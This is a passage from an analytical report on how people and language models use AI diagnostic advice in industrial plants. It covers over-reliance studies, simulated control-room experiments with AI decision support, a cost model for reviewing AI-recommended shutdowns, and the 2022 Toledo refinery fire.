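| Wrong | Wrong | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The largest loss came from good advice that the language models did not use. The classifier could have corrected them in 295 cases, but they missed the correction in 140. They gave up a right answer because of a wrong diagnosis much less often, in 15 of 99 cases.

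The net-gain formula gives the same result if the classifier is the AI and the language model is its reviewer. The language models corrected 87 of the classifier's 175 errors, or 49.7%, and spoiled 149 of its 875 right answers, or 17.0%:

(0.167 × 0.497) − (0.833 × 0.170) ≈ −0.059

The review corrected half of the classifier's errors but still lowered accuracy, because it also changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong, so spoiling more than a tenth of its correct diagnoses was enough to outweigh the corrections.

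Models differed widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 useful corrections but kept only 3 of its 12 right answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers and accepted none of the 15 corrections available to it. Its accuracy matched the classifier's both before and after the advice.

Kim tried several remedies. Telling the models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either cut the harmful changes from 15 to 6 but raised the missed corrections from 140 to 161. When the prompt also included the model's own first diagnosis, there were no harmful changes, but the missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy fell to 72.2%. Using a different classifier left the gap almost unchanged at 5.7 points. At a higher reasoning setting, four of the models gained 5.2 points in unaided accuracy but only 2.2 points in final accuracy,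 and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The bearing results are less clear. In the 22 comparisons with enough errors to analyse, the combination was reliably worse than its better source in three and reliably better in one. The other 18 were inconclusive. Kim left the Case Western data out of this count because the classifiers made too few errors there, although all 28 estimates put the combination below its better source. On the Lam machine, Kim tested only deliberately chosen advice. The reviewer abandoned 6 of 23 right answers when given a wrong diagnosis and none in the repeats.

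Kim is the only author, and the preprint has not passed peer review. A language model may handle advice differently from a technician, and it cannot inspect the machine in person. Kim selected the classifier partly because it disagreed with the models often enough to study, so the possible gain from other pairs of sources may be smaller than the oracle suggests. The prompt described the classifier's answer as a prior and "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to discount it. The main test covers only some of the simulator's faults, and benchmark data of this kind have weaknesses.

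Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, another single-author preprint, reports a much better result. Wu let a language model overrule a probabilistic fault diagnosis and claims a gain of more than 28 points over baseline models on simulated data. However, Kim's combination also beat one of its sources by a wide margin, and a plant needs to know how a combination compares with the best single source available.

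### What people do with AI advice

Most experiments with people come from outside industry. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a review stage.

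The outcome depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced vibration specialist may improve the AI's diagnoses, while a new technician may make them worse.

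In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI. Across 420 papers, they find that people working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could support the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

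The best evidence from a factory is more encouraging. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a quality score from an AI. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect.

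| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI predictions that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Right AI predictions that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Balanced accuracy (AI alone: 95.6%) | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Net gain in ordinary accuracy | −4.2 points | +1.1 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards passed. The last row applies the net-gain formula. The AI's detection rate and balanced accuracy imply five errors on the 200 boards, or 97.5% accuracy. Workers who saw only the score corrected most of those errors but also rejected 6.5% of the 195 correct predictions. With the heatmap, workers rejected only 1.4%, which was low enough to make the review useful. Workers took about five seconds per board in both versions.

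Since the AI made only five errors, the correction rates depend on how easy those errors were to see. The experiment also had no group without AI, so the workers might have done as well alone. The results may not apply to diagnosing a compressor's vibration, because the cause usually isn't visible in a picture the way a missing component is.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised the share of correct AI predictions that the radiologists followed from 72.4% to 82.1%, but lowered the share of wrong ones they overruled from 57.7% to 50.8%. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps, against 82.2% for the AI alone. By ordinary accuracy, however, the formula gives a loss of about 11 points. The two results differ because the radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with the AI's 71.4%, but also raised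 many false alarms. A plant where missed faults matter more than unnecessary stops might accept that trade-off, so it should calculate the net gain separately for each kind of error.

### When the advice is wrong

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both as rates when a person's first answer differs from the AI's. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right AI answers that the person does not switch to. Over-reliance lowers the correction rate, and under-reliance raises the spoiling rate.

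The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of over-reliance, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8% and very experienced radiologists 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups scored about 80%. The percentages for wrong suggestions are correction rates, and the 40% in the compressor example is close to that of the most experienced group.

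The effect was smaller in other experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis from an X-ray before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). At the overall rates, feedback would make people more accurate than they were alone if the AI was right in more than about a quarter of cases, though they might still be less accurate than the AI alone.

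People also tend to agree with an AI when diagnosing industrial faults, at least in a simulator. Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, found that 85% of participants followed an AI's wrong diagnosis although they reported less trust in it. In the three face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance also fell steeply when the AI was wrong. But mistakes had no consequences for participants in those experiments, so they may have been more willing to agree than an operator who would be held responsible for a wrecked machine.

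The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If technicians can accept the AI's diagnosis with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, they will probably correct fewer wrong diagnoses.

No published study appears to have measured how often working maintenance staff correct wrong AI diagnoses on their own machines, and how often they replace correct ones with wrong ones. *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* covers a similar subject, but in a controlled laboratory experiment. The Siemens workers were experienced staff doing a familiar task, but they inspected finished products rather than diagnosing equipment. Until such a study exists,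 a plant has to measure the two rates from its own cases.

### When explanations help

Explanations made the Siemens workers more accurate, but the wider evidence is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations or of stated AI confidence. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, but may not have caused it. In a simulated chocolate factory, highlights on the images made inspectors faster, but *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) concludes that they can discourage people from analysing the image themselves.

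The disagreement may arise partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A heatmap on a circuit board makes checking easy because the worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a part is missing. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed legal documents with AI generally outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the AI, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. Checking a stated requirement against a document may be similarly easy.

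An explanation can also be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested the effect of incorrect explanations on 200 people, using synthetic time series, which resemble sensor data more than pictures do. Participants used the explanations to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Their predictions became less accurate when only 70% of the explanation was correct, but the result at 85% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A technician may therefore find an explanation convincing without understanding it.

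Leaving out the AI's verdict may work better than explaining it. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people saw only cases where the AI was not very confident. When they received the AI's evidence without its conclusion, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. Showing the AI's judgement led to over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem when people saw the AI's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

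Showing the AI's confidence may be more useful than showing a visual explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped people match their reliance to the AI's correctness, while visual explanations made no significant difference. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

### What makes a correction possible

To correct a wrong diagnosis, a reviewer usually has to know or find the right one and then keep to it despite the AI's advice. In Kim's data, when the classifier was wrong, the language models alone were right in 99 of 175 cases (57%), and they kept 84 of those 99 answers after seeing its advice. Keeping all 99 would have raised the correction rate only from 50% to about 58%, so the models would have needed to know more to do much better.

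The reviewer may have information that the AI lacks. For example, if the AI cannot read the maintenance log, the reviewer may be the only one who knows that a coupling was repaired last month. Operators may also know that a probe has given false readings since a cable was damaged, or a technician may find a loose mounting bolt on the machine.

Such information can keep a review useful even when the AI is very accurate. If a handheld reading and the repair log raise the reviewer's correction rate from 40% to 60% and lower the spoiling rate from 5% to 2.5%, the net gain with the 95% accurate AI rises from −2.75 to about +0.6 percentage points. The plant might get part of this gain more cheaply by connecting the repair log to the AI, but the reviewer would then need other information to remain as useful.

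Written reference information may also help people notice bad advice. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in video games. The AI's mistakes made them less accurate, but less so when they had detailed reference information. That information made no significant difference without the AI, and testers did best with both.

If the technician writes down the most likely fault before seeing the AI's diagnosis, the AI can't influence that first judgement, and any disagreement is visible and can prompt another measurement. Both *Trusting the Tool* and the face-matching study cite evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI, though the face-matching study describes this evidence as preliminary. The plant can also use these records to measure the technician's accuracy without AI, which it needs for the comparison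 with the better source.

A first judgement can also make people stubborn. Kim's language models missed far more corrections when the prompt repeated their own earlier diagnosis, although the order of the prompt may have contributed. Technicians may do the same if changing their minds looks like admitting a mistake. It would be sensible to require a reason from them whether they keep their first answer or change it.

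The evidence must also suit the fault. Kim showed the language models the Case Western bearing recordings in two forms. The first gave general statistics, such as the share of vibration energy in each frequency band, and the second added the frequencies at which particular defects should appear. In one recording, a defect in the bearing's outer ring should have produced a peak at 107.3 Hz, and the data contained one at 108.4 Hz, more than 23 times stronger than the background. In cases that the models could already diagnose from either form, wrong advice overturned right answers less often with the second form, by an average of 25 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 41).

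When Kim only grouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by plant subsystem, without adding physical information, the models were no better at resisting wrong advice. The offshore compressor in this example runs on an oil film and has no rolling elements, so its reviewer needs different evidence from that in the Case Western recordings. The useful clue was how the shaft moved as speed and load rose, which pointed to the coupling. A screen with only a vibration total and the words "bearing wear, 83%" would not have shown that movement.

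Before anyone relies on a piece of evidence, a plant can test whether it distinguishes between the possible faults. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI diagnosis system with this test built in. Ordinary software tries each measurement tool on labelled examples of the possible faults, and a tool's result counts as checked support for a diagnosis only if the tool passes. Other results may suggest what to examine next. The paper reports that the system scored better overall than those it was compared with, on bearing and motor data that include a customer's industrial test set. Engineers can run the same check on a human reviewer's screen by taking past faults with a known cause and seeing whether the displayed readings would have told them apart.

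## Alarm handling: what AI advice did for operators in simulated control rooms

Unlike a specialist diagnosing a worn bearing, an operator answering an alarm has to act on the plant as well as diagnose the fault, and may have only minutes to do both, often while other alarms are sounding. AI advice could help the operator find the right response sooner, but it also adds to what the operator has to read.

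The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant, where Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four control room set-ups in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. The team has published several papers on this experiment, which count as one piece of evidence because their participants overlap.

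### Four groups and three faults

Each group's set-up differed from the previous one by a single feature.

| Group | People analysed | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | 23 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | 21 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | 21 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The effect of the AI is the difference between groups 3 and 4. The difference between groups 1 and 4 also includes any effect of the colours and the on-screen procedures.

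Participants in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) prepared by watching a five-minute video and then training for 30 to 45 minutes on the plant and its procedures. They worked at three screens, which showed the whole plant, the section they had opened, and a support display with the alarm list. The simulator had 80 alarms, including some deliberate nuisance alarms.

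In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. A pump kept drawing methanol out of the tank, so the pressure fell until the operator switched the nitrogen supply to manual and set the flow. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down the pump in the meantime. In the third, a temperature controller failed and set off an alarm flood. Only a field technician could repair that fault, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Everyone did the scenarios in this order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results of the third, which was also the hardest.

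Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the AI produced its advice. Its main part was a dynamic influence diagram, which is a probability model of the plant that also contains the possible actions and the cost of their outcomes. The team built it mainly from physical equations. If the readings contradicted each other, for example because the nitrogen control was on automatic but the flow was too low, the model inferred a fault. It then projected the plant ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

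*expected utility of an action = sum, over all possible plant states, of (utility of the action in that state × probability of the state given the readings)*

The model could recommend only a range of values, so a second program, trained by trial and error, proposed an exact setting. For the first fault, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the second program proposed 5.6. If the exact setting had been outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range.

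A box on the support display showed the operator the fault, its possible consequences and a shortened procedure. Nothing changed in the plant until the operator carried out the steps. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot show how often operators would have caught a mistake.

### Faster responses to the two easier faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues give average times, in seconds, for 21 people with the AI and 21 without it.

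| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: from the fault to switching to manual | 276 | 107 |
| Scenario 1: from the fault to the last valve adjustment | 339 | 259 |
| Scenario 2: from the fault to switching to manual | 267 | 63 |
| Scenario 2: from the fault to switching to the backup | 361 | 155 |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance, but the other three are clear. People with the AI took the first step about three minutes sooner. Amazu and colleagues also found that people with the AI cleared the low-pressure alarm faster in both scenarios and set off fewer alarms. If working operators gained as much time on the invented compressor, those responding to hot oil would have about seven minutes to spare instead of four.

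Part of this gain came from earlier warning. Response time was measured from the start of the fault, and the AI could report the fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to wait for the alarm or notice the falling pressure themselves. The experiment does not separate the time saved by the early warning from the time saved by the advice, so a plant might get much of the benefit from an anomaly detector that makes no recommendations.

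People with the AI also had better "overall performance", but in these two scenarios that grade depended only on recovery time, so it repeats the recovery-time result. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, the next quarter as good and everyone else as poor.

Error rates did not differ between the two groups in either scenario. Almost everyone succeeded in the first scenario, with or without AI. In the second, outcomes were less severe with the AI, on a scale from a safe state through air in the tank to a shutdown or an implosion (p = 0.004). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two set-ups were equal.

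### What happened in the alarm flood

In the third scenario, "response time" instead means the time of the operator's last action before the temperature ran away, so it measures how long the operator kept the plant stable. Higher values are better, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds. The name is misleading, and even Amazu and colleagues describe a higher value as a drawback at one point.

People without the AI kept the plant stable for 788 seconds on average, and people with it for 680. The AI group may have done worse, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06 in one paper and 0.08 in the other). Neither the error rate (p = 0.176) nor the severity of the outcome (p = 0.276) differed significantly between the groups. People with the AI acknowledged more alarms, which was the only significant difference.

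The experiment found no significant difference, but its groups were too small to rule out an effect of the AI. Suppose 36% of people succeed without the AI, which is one of the paper's estimates. With 21 people in each group, the AI would have to raise that share to about 78% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Colouring the alarms by priority helped in the alarm flood, even without AI. Group 2, which had the colours, made fewer errors than group 1, which did not (p = 0.034), and kept the plant stable for longer (p = 0.002). The colours showed people which alarm to deal with first but did not reduce the number of alarms, which was about the same in both groups. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people in group 1 followed the wrong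 procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical, and looked for the right procedure only after the wrong one had failed.

This result also needs some caution, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests to compare groups 1 and 2, and chance alone would on average put one or two of them below 0.05. The difference in error rates would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. It is still believable, because the longer stable time and the less severe outcomes (p = 0.054) are consistent with it.

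Group 1 did better than group 2 on one measure, the accuracy of cooling settings (p = 0.008). But accuracy here means closeness to the middle of a fixed range in the written procedure, and the best setting changes as the reactor heats up. Group 2 still did better overall, which suggests that this is a poor measure of performance in an alarm flood.

Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success in the flood with two statistical models.

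| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

One model ranks the AI group first and the other ranks it third. The logistic regression uses a single coefficient for group, which treats the four set-ups as equally spaced steps. This forces each added feature to shift the estimate in the same direction, and by the same amount in easy and hard scenarios. The Bayesian network lets the effect vary by scenario, so its ranking is more believable. Even so, if its percentages were simple shares of the people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between groups 2 and 4 would run from about −7 to +49 percentage points.

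The AI may have helped less in the alarm flood because operators had to keep returning to its advice. For the first two faults, they could follow a few steps and be finished. In the flood, which was the third scenario, the AI proposed a new cooling setting whenever the reactor temperature deviated, while other alarms also needed attention. A supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to.

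### Whether operators understood the plant less

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant, understanding why, and being able to predict what will happen next. A reviewer needs this awareness in order to notice when advice is wrong or has stopped working.

Two papers from the project seem to disagree about how the AI affected operators' awareness. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, state in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a trade-off: operators performed better but were less aware. Both papers compare 23 people without the AI and 25 with it, although Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47. These appear to be the same people, groups 3 and 4 of the main experiment, with their results interpreted differently.

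Abbas and colleagues report results that support the trade-off. Scores on both measures of awareness were lower with the AI, and they repeat in their discussion that awareness was lower. They claim an increase only in the abstract and conclusion.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in scores on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding after each scenario. People may not be able to report a loss of awareness this way, because they do not know what they have missed.

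For the second measure, called SPAM, researchers asked each person three questions while the simulation kept running and scored the answers from 1 to 5. People with the AI scored significantly lower, but the comparison was not fair because the questions and their timing differed. Most people had to say which alarm to verify first and why it had sounded, while the AI group had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The AI group could also get its first question as early as the second minute, while the others usually got theirs around the sixth.

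The third question, asked after participants had taken action, was what would now change in the plant and why. The AI group also scored significantly lower here, and because everyone got the same question, different wording cannot explain the result. However, the scoring still depended on researchers who could probably see which display each participant was using. On balance, the evidence suggests a real loss of awareness, but it comes from one experiment.

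Abbas and colleagues may have based their claim of an increase on a comparison within the AI group. People who followed the AI's advice more closely had higher SPAM scores. But two of the three SPAM questions were about that advice, so anyone who paid attention to it would have found them easier to answer.

The effect on workload was smaller than the papers suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but the overall score on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Of its six parts, only frustration was lower, so the AI seems to have made the work less annoying but not less demanding. Heart rates were also slightly lower, but the difference was of borderline significance and the data came from only 31 people.

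When operators review AI advice, the loss of awareness may matter more than the lower frustration. An operator who switches to the backup nitrogen supply in one minute but does not know how the pressure should change next will be slow to notice if the switch was a mistake.

### A nuclear experiment and a supplier's pilots

Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues tested a support system for nuclear control rooms on 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. The students had to identify which abnormal operating procedure applied. With the system, errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. The students also reported less mental workload, but the experiment did not measure situation awareness.

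These results match the formaldehyde experiment on speed but are more favourable on errors. The difference may be due to the task, since choosing a procedure is a single decision and keeping a reactor stable takes continuous attention. The nuclear system also filtered out irrelevant information and put critical alarms first. Some of its benefit may therefore have come from prioritisation, the one feature that reduced errors in the formaldehyde plant's alarm flood.

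Neither experiment used working operators. The control system supplier Honeywell claims that its AI gave 5 to 10 minutes' warning in pilot projects at Chevron and TotalEnergies, but that figure does not show how many of the warnings were false or what the operators did with the extra time.

The value of such a warning also depends on how a plant uses it. On the compressor, a warning ten minutes before the oil temperature alarm would come 70 minutes before the hazard. If the plant allows only half of the available time for the whole response, operators gain five minutes. Their spare time rises from four minutes to nine, which is still too short for the 15-minute call to the vibration specialist.

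### Which features saved time and which moved the effort

The priority colours gave the most benefit for their complexity. They were the simplest of the three additions and helped most when operators were busiest. During the alarm flood, group 2 silenced and acknowledged more alarms than group 1, so the colours did not reduce the number of clicks, but operators spent less of their effort working out where to start.

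Moving the procedures from paper to a screen had a smaller effect. In the first scenario, people set the nitrogen valve sooner (p = 0.029). In the second, fewer people did poorly, but fewer also reached the top grade. In the alarm flood, the on-screen procedures made no significant difference to errors. People still had to find the right entry, and some opened the wrong one because they misread the alarm's name. The researchers suggest that double-clicking an alarm should open its procedure, so that people don't have to search for it.

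The AI also reduced the searching. In the first scenario, people with the AI opened fewer procedures, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at its advice than at the procedures. But the AI also added work. The full procedures were still on the screen beside the short version, and people who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Many others preferred the procedures from the start, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time.

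Operators also had to click a button to accept each suggestion, and they often forgot. Several did not notice the suggestion at first, and some skipped steps needed to solve the problem. If a plant used such clicks as proof of review, its log would omit some people who had read the advice and would not show whether those who clicked had checked anything.

The harm from poor button design can outweigh the benefit of any of these features. One participant tried to close a window and pressed the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. In a real plant, this would have caused an unnecessary shutdown, even without any wrong advice.

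Amazu and colleagues recommend that the AI not show its suggestions immediately, so that operators rely on their own judgement first and open the advice if they need it. This might protect their understanding of the plant, but it would lose some of the three minutes gained on the easier faults. As a compromise, the AI could report the detected fault and the readings behind it at once, but show the recommended action only when the operator clicks for it. The operator would get the early warning and still have to think about the response. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so a plant would have to try it in its own simulator.

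## Stopping production: when a review is worth its delay

Reviewing a recommended stop can prevent a needless shutdown, but a real fault gets worse during the review. If the fault threatens only equipment and output, the plant can compare the money saved by avoiding needless shutdowns with the cost of the delay.

### What the review saves

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a fleet of gas compressors like the one with the worn bearing, and its AI recommends 200 stops a year. Sixty are for real faults that would wreck the machine, and the other 140 are for machines that could safely have kept running. A stop costs €50,000 in lost production and inspection. A missed fault costs €600,000, including repairs and the longer outage. The reviewer approves 90% of the necessary stops and rejects 80% of the unnecessary ones.

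| | Obey every recommendation | Review that takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults stopped in time | 60 | 54 |
| Unnecessary stops | 140 | 28 |
| Missed faults | 0 | 6 |
| Cost of stops | €10.0 million | €4.1 million |
| Cost of missed faults | €0 | €3.6 million |
| Total | €10.0 million | €7.7 million |

The review saves a net €2.3 million a year. The reviewer prevents 112 unnecessary stops, which saves €5.6 million, but also rejects six real faults. Each of those faults costs €550,000 more than a stop would have, for a total of €3.3 million.

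This saving depends on the AI being wrong most of the time. As with diagnosis, a better AI can make the same review not worth doing. With the same 60 real faults but fewer than 83 false alarms, the review would lose money even if the reviewer answered instantly.

A missed fault costs twelve times as much as a stop, so in any single decision the reviewer should let the machine run only if the chance of a real fault is below one in twelve. It is not enough that the alarm is probably false. The reviewer in the example meets this standard, because only six of the 118 rejected recommendations, about one in twenty, concern real faults.

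### How quickly waiting uses up the saving

Now suppose the review takes time, and real faults turn into failures at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so that roughly 10% of the faulty machines still running fail in each hour. The chance that a given fault has become a failure by the end of the delay is

*1 − exp(−rate × delay)*

where exp is the exponential function. Only the 54 confirmed faults matter here. Waiting does no harm to a healthy machine, and the six rejected faults end in failure anyway. Each confirmed fault that fails during the review adds €550,000, so the annual loss from waiting is

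*confirmed faults × extra cost of failure × (1 − exp(−rate × delay))*

The break-even delay is the delay at which this loss equals the saving from a review that takes no time:

*1 − exp(−rate × delay) = saving ÷ (confirmed faults × extra cost of failure)*

For the compressors, the right-hand side is 2.3 ÷ (54 × 0.55), or 0.077. The saving is gone once 7.7% of the confirmed faults have led to failures during the review. The break-even delay in hours is therefore −ln(1 − 0.077) ÷ rate, or about 0.081 ÷ rate.

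| Average time to failure | Rate per hour | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 10 hours | 0.1 | 48 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.01 | 8 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 3.4 days |

With these costs and this reviewer, the break-even delay is always about 8% of the average time to failure. The company should aim well below this upper limit. At a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, each minute of average delay costs about €50,000 a year, the cost of one stop. A 15-minute review would keep about €1.6 million of the saving.

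The delay includes any time spent waiting for a busy reviewer, but not time the company would have needed anyway. If operators need 20 minutes to prepare an orderly shutdown, a review that starts when they do adds delay only if it takes longer than 20 minutes.

The formula assumes that every fault has the same constant failure rate, but rates vary in real fleets. Suppose one fault in ten fails at a rate of 1 per hour and the rest at 0.01 per hour. The break-even delay is then about 67 minutes, and by that point the fast faults account for 87% of the losses from waiting. If the company can recognise these faults, for example from a steepening vibration trend, it should stop those machines at once and give the reviewer much longer for the others.

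### Finding real numbers for the formula

Published downtime costs are a poor substitute for a plant's own figures. A survey by Senseye, which sells software that predicts equipment failures, put the cost at $1.3 million an hour in car manufacturing, according to Assembly Magazine. Senseye's strategist said that large manufacturers in almost all sectors could lose well over $100,000 an hour. Senseye has an interest in high figures because it sells its software as a way to reduce downtime. The US standards institute NIST estimated that preventable maintenance problems cost American manufacturers $119.1 billion in 2016, but that total excludes refineries and chemical plants and can't be used to work out the cost of a single stop.

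Offshore production figures are closer to the compressor's situation. The North Sea Transition Authority's *Industry boosts efficiency to deliver millions more barrels from existing fields* (2026) reports that British operators produced 76% of their maximum potential output in 2025. This was up one percentage point from the year before, or 21,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, and the regulator attributes the gain partly to fewer unplanned shutdowns. Offshore Engineer's older article *Is North Sea efficiency that bad?* attributes about 15% of unplanned plant losses to compression systems, with causes including lubrication and gas seals.

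These figures are a check on the invented €50,000. At an assumed €50 a barrel, that is the value of 1,000 barrels, or 72 minutes of output from a platform producing 20,000 barrels a day. The figure may suit a compressor with a spare beside it, but it is too low for one whose shutdown stops a whole platform for a day. If a stop cost €200,000 and a missed fault €750,000, the break-even delay at a rate of 0.1 per hour would rise from 48 minutes to about ten hours. The owner also has to decide whether the lost output is gone or only postponed, since oil left in the ground may still be sold later.

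One year of data can mislead because the duration of unplanned shutdowns can change a lot between years. It was 42% lower in 2019 than in 2018, according to the North Sea Transition Authority's *UKCS 2019 Production Efficiency Report*.

A plant can estimate the failure rate from its own maintenance records by dividing the number of failures by the total hours that machines ran with a known fault. For example, four failures in 400 hours give a rate of 0.01 per hour and a break-even delay of 8 hours. With so few failures, however, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.003 to 0.026 per hour, which puts the break-even delay between 3 and 30 hours. The plant should plan with 3 hours until it has more cases.

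Unnecessary stops are easier to count, as long as someone inspects the machine after each stop and records whether it had a fault that required stopping.

### A refinery that kept running

None of the following accidents involved AI advice, but in each of them people had reason to stop and kept going.

On 20 September 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to that morning, when a relief valve opened and closed so violently that it shook a pipe carrying naphtha, a flammable liquid. About 25 minutes before the pipe gave way, an operator beside it warned over the radio that it could not take much more and asked for approval to shut off the valve.

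The refinery stopped that unit but kept the crude oil unit upstream running, although there were now fewer places to send its naphtha. Excess pressure in the crude tower opened relief valves at least 11 times that day. In the afternoon, managers and process engineers met to review the situation and decided they did not need to shut the crude unit down or put it on circulation, a holding mode in which oil goes round without new feed. They noted some steps to steady the tower, but the night shift apparently never received them.

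At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum. The naphtha filled another tower in about 14 minutes and spilled over into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. Within about seven more minutes, the liquid had passed the top of that drum's level gauges. A high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, and 55 alarms reached the console before the operator radioed for help at 6:17. The two brothers, who may have thought the liquid was mostly water, drained it onto the ground. It ignited at 6:46. Property damage, including loss of use, came to about $597 million.

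Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. A commonly accepted limit for one operator is ten alarms in ten minutes. One operator told investigators that he had considered the evening's events a "normal upset". The CSB lists both the alarm flood and the failure to shut down or circulate among the contributing causes.

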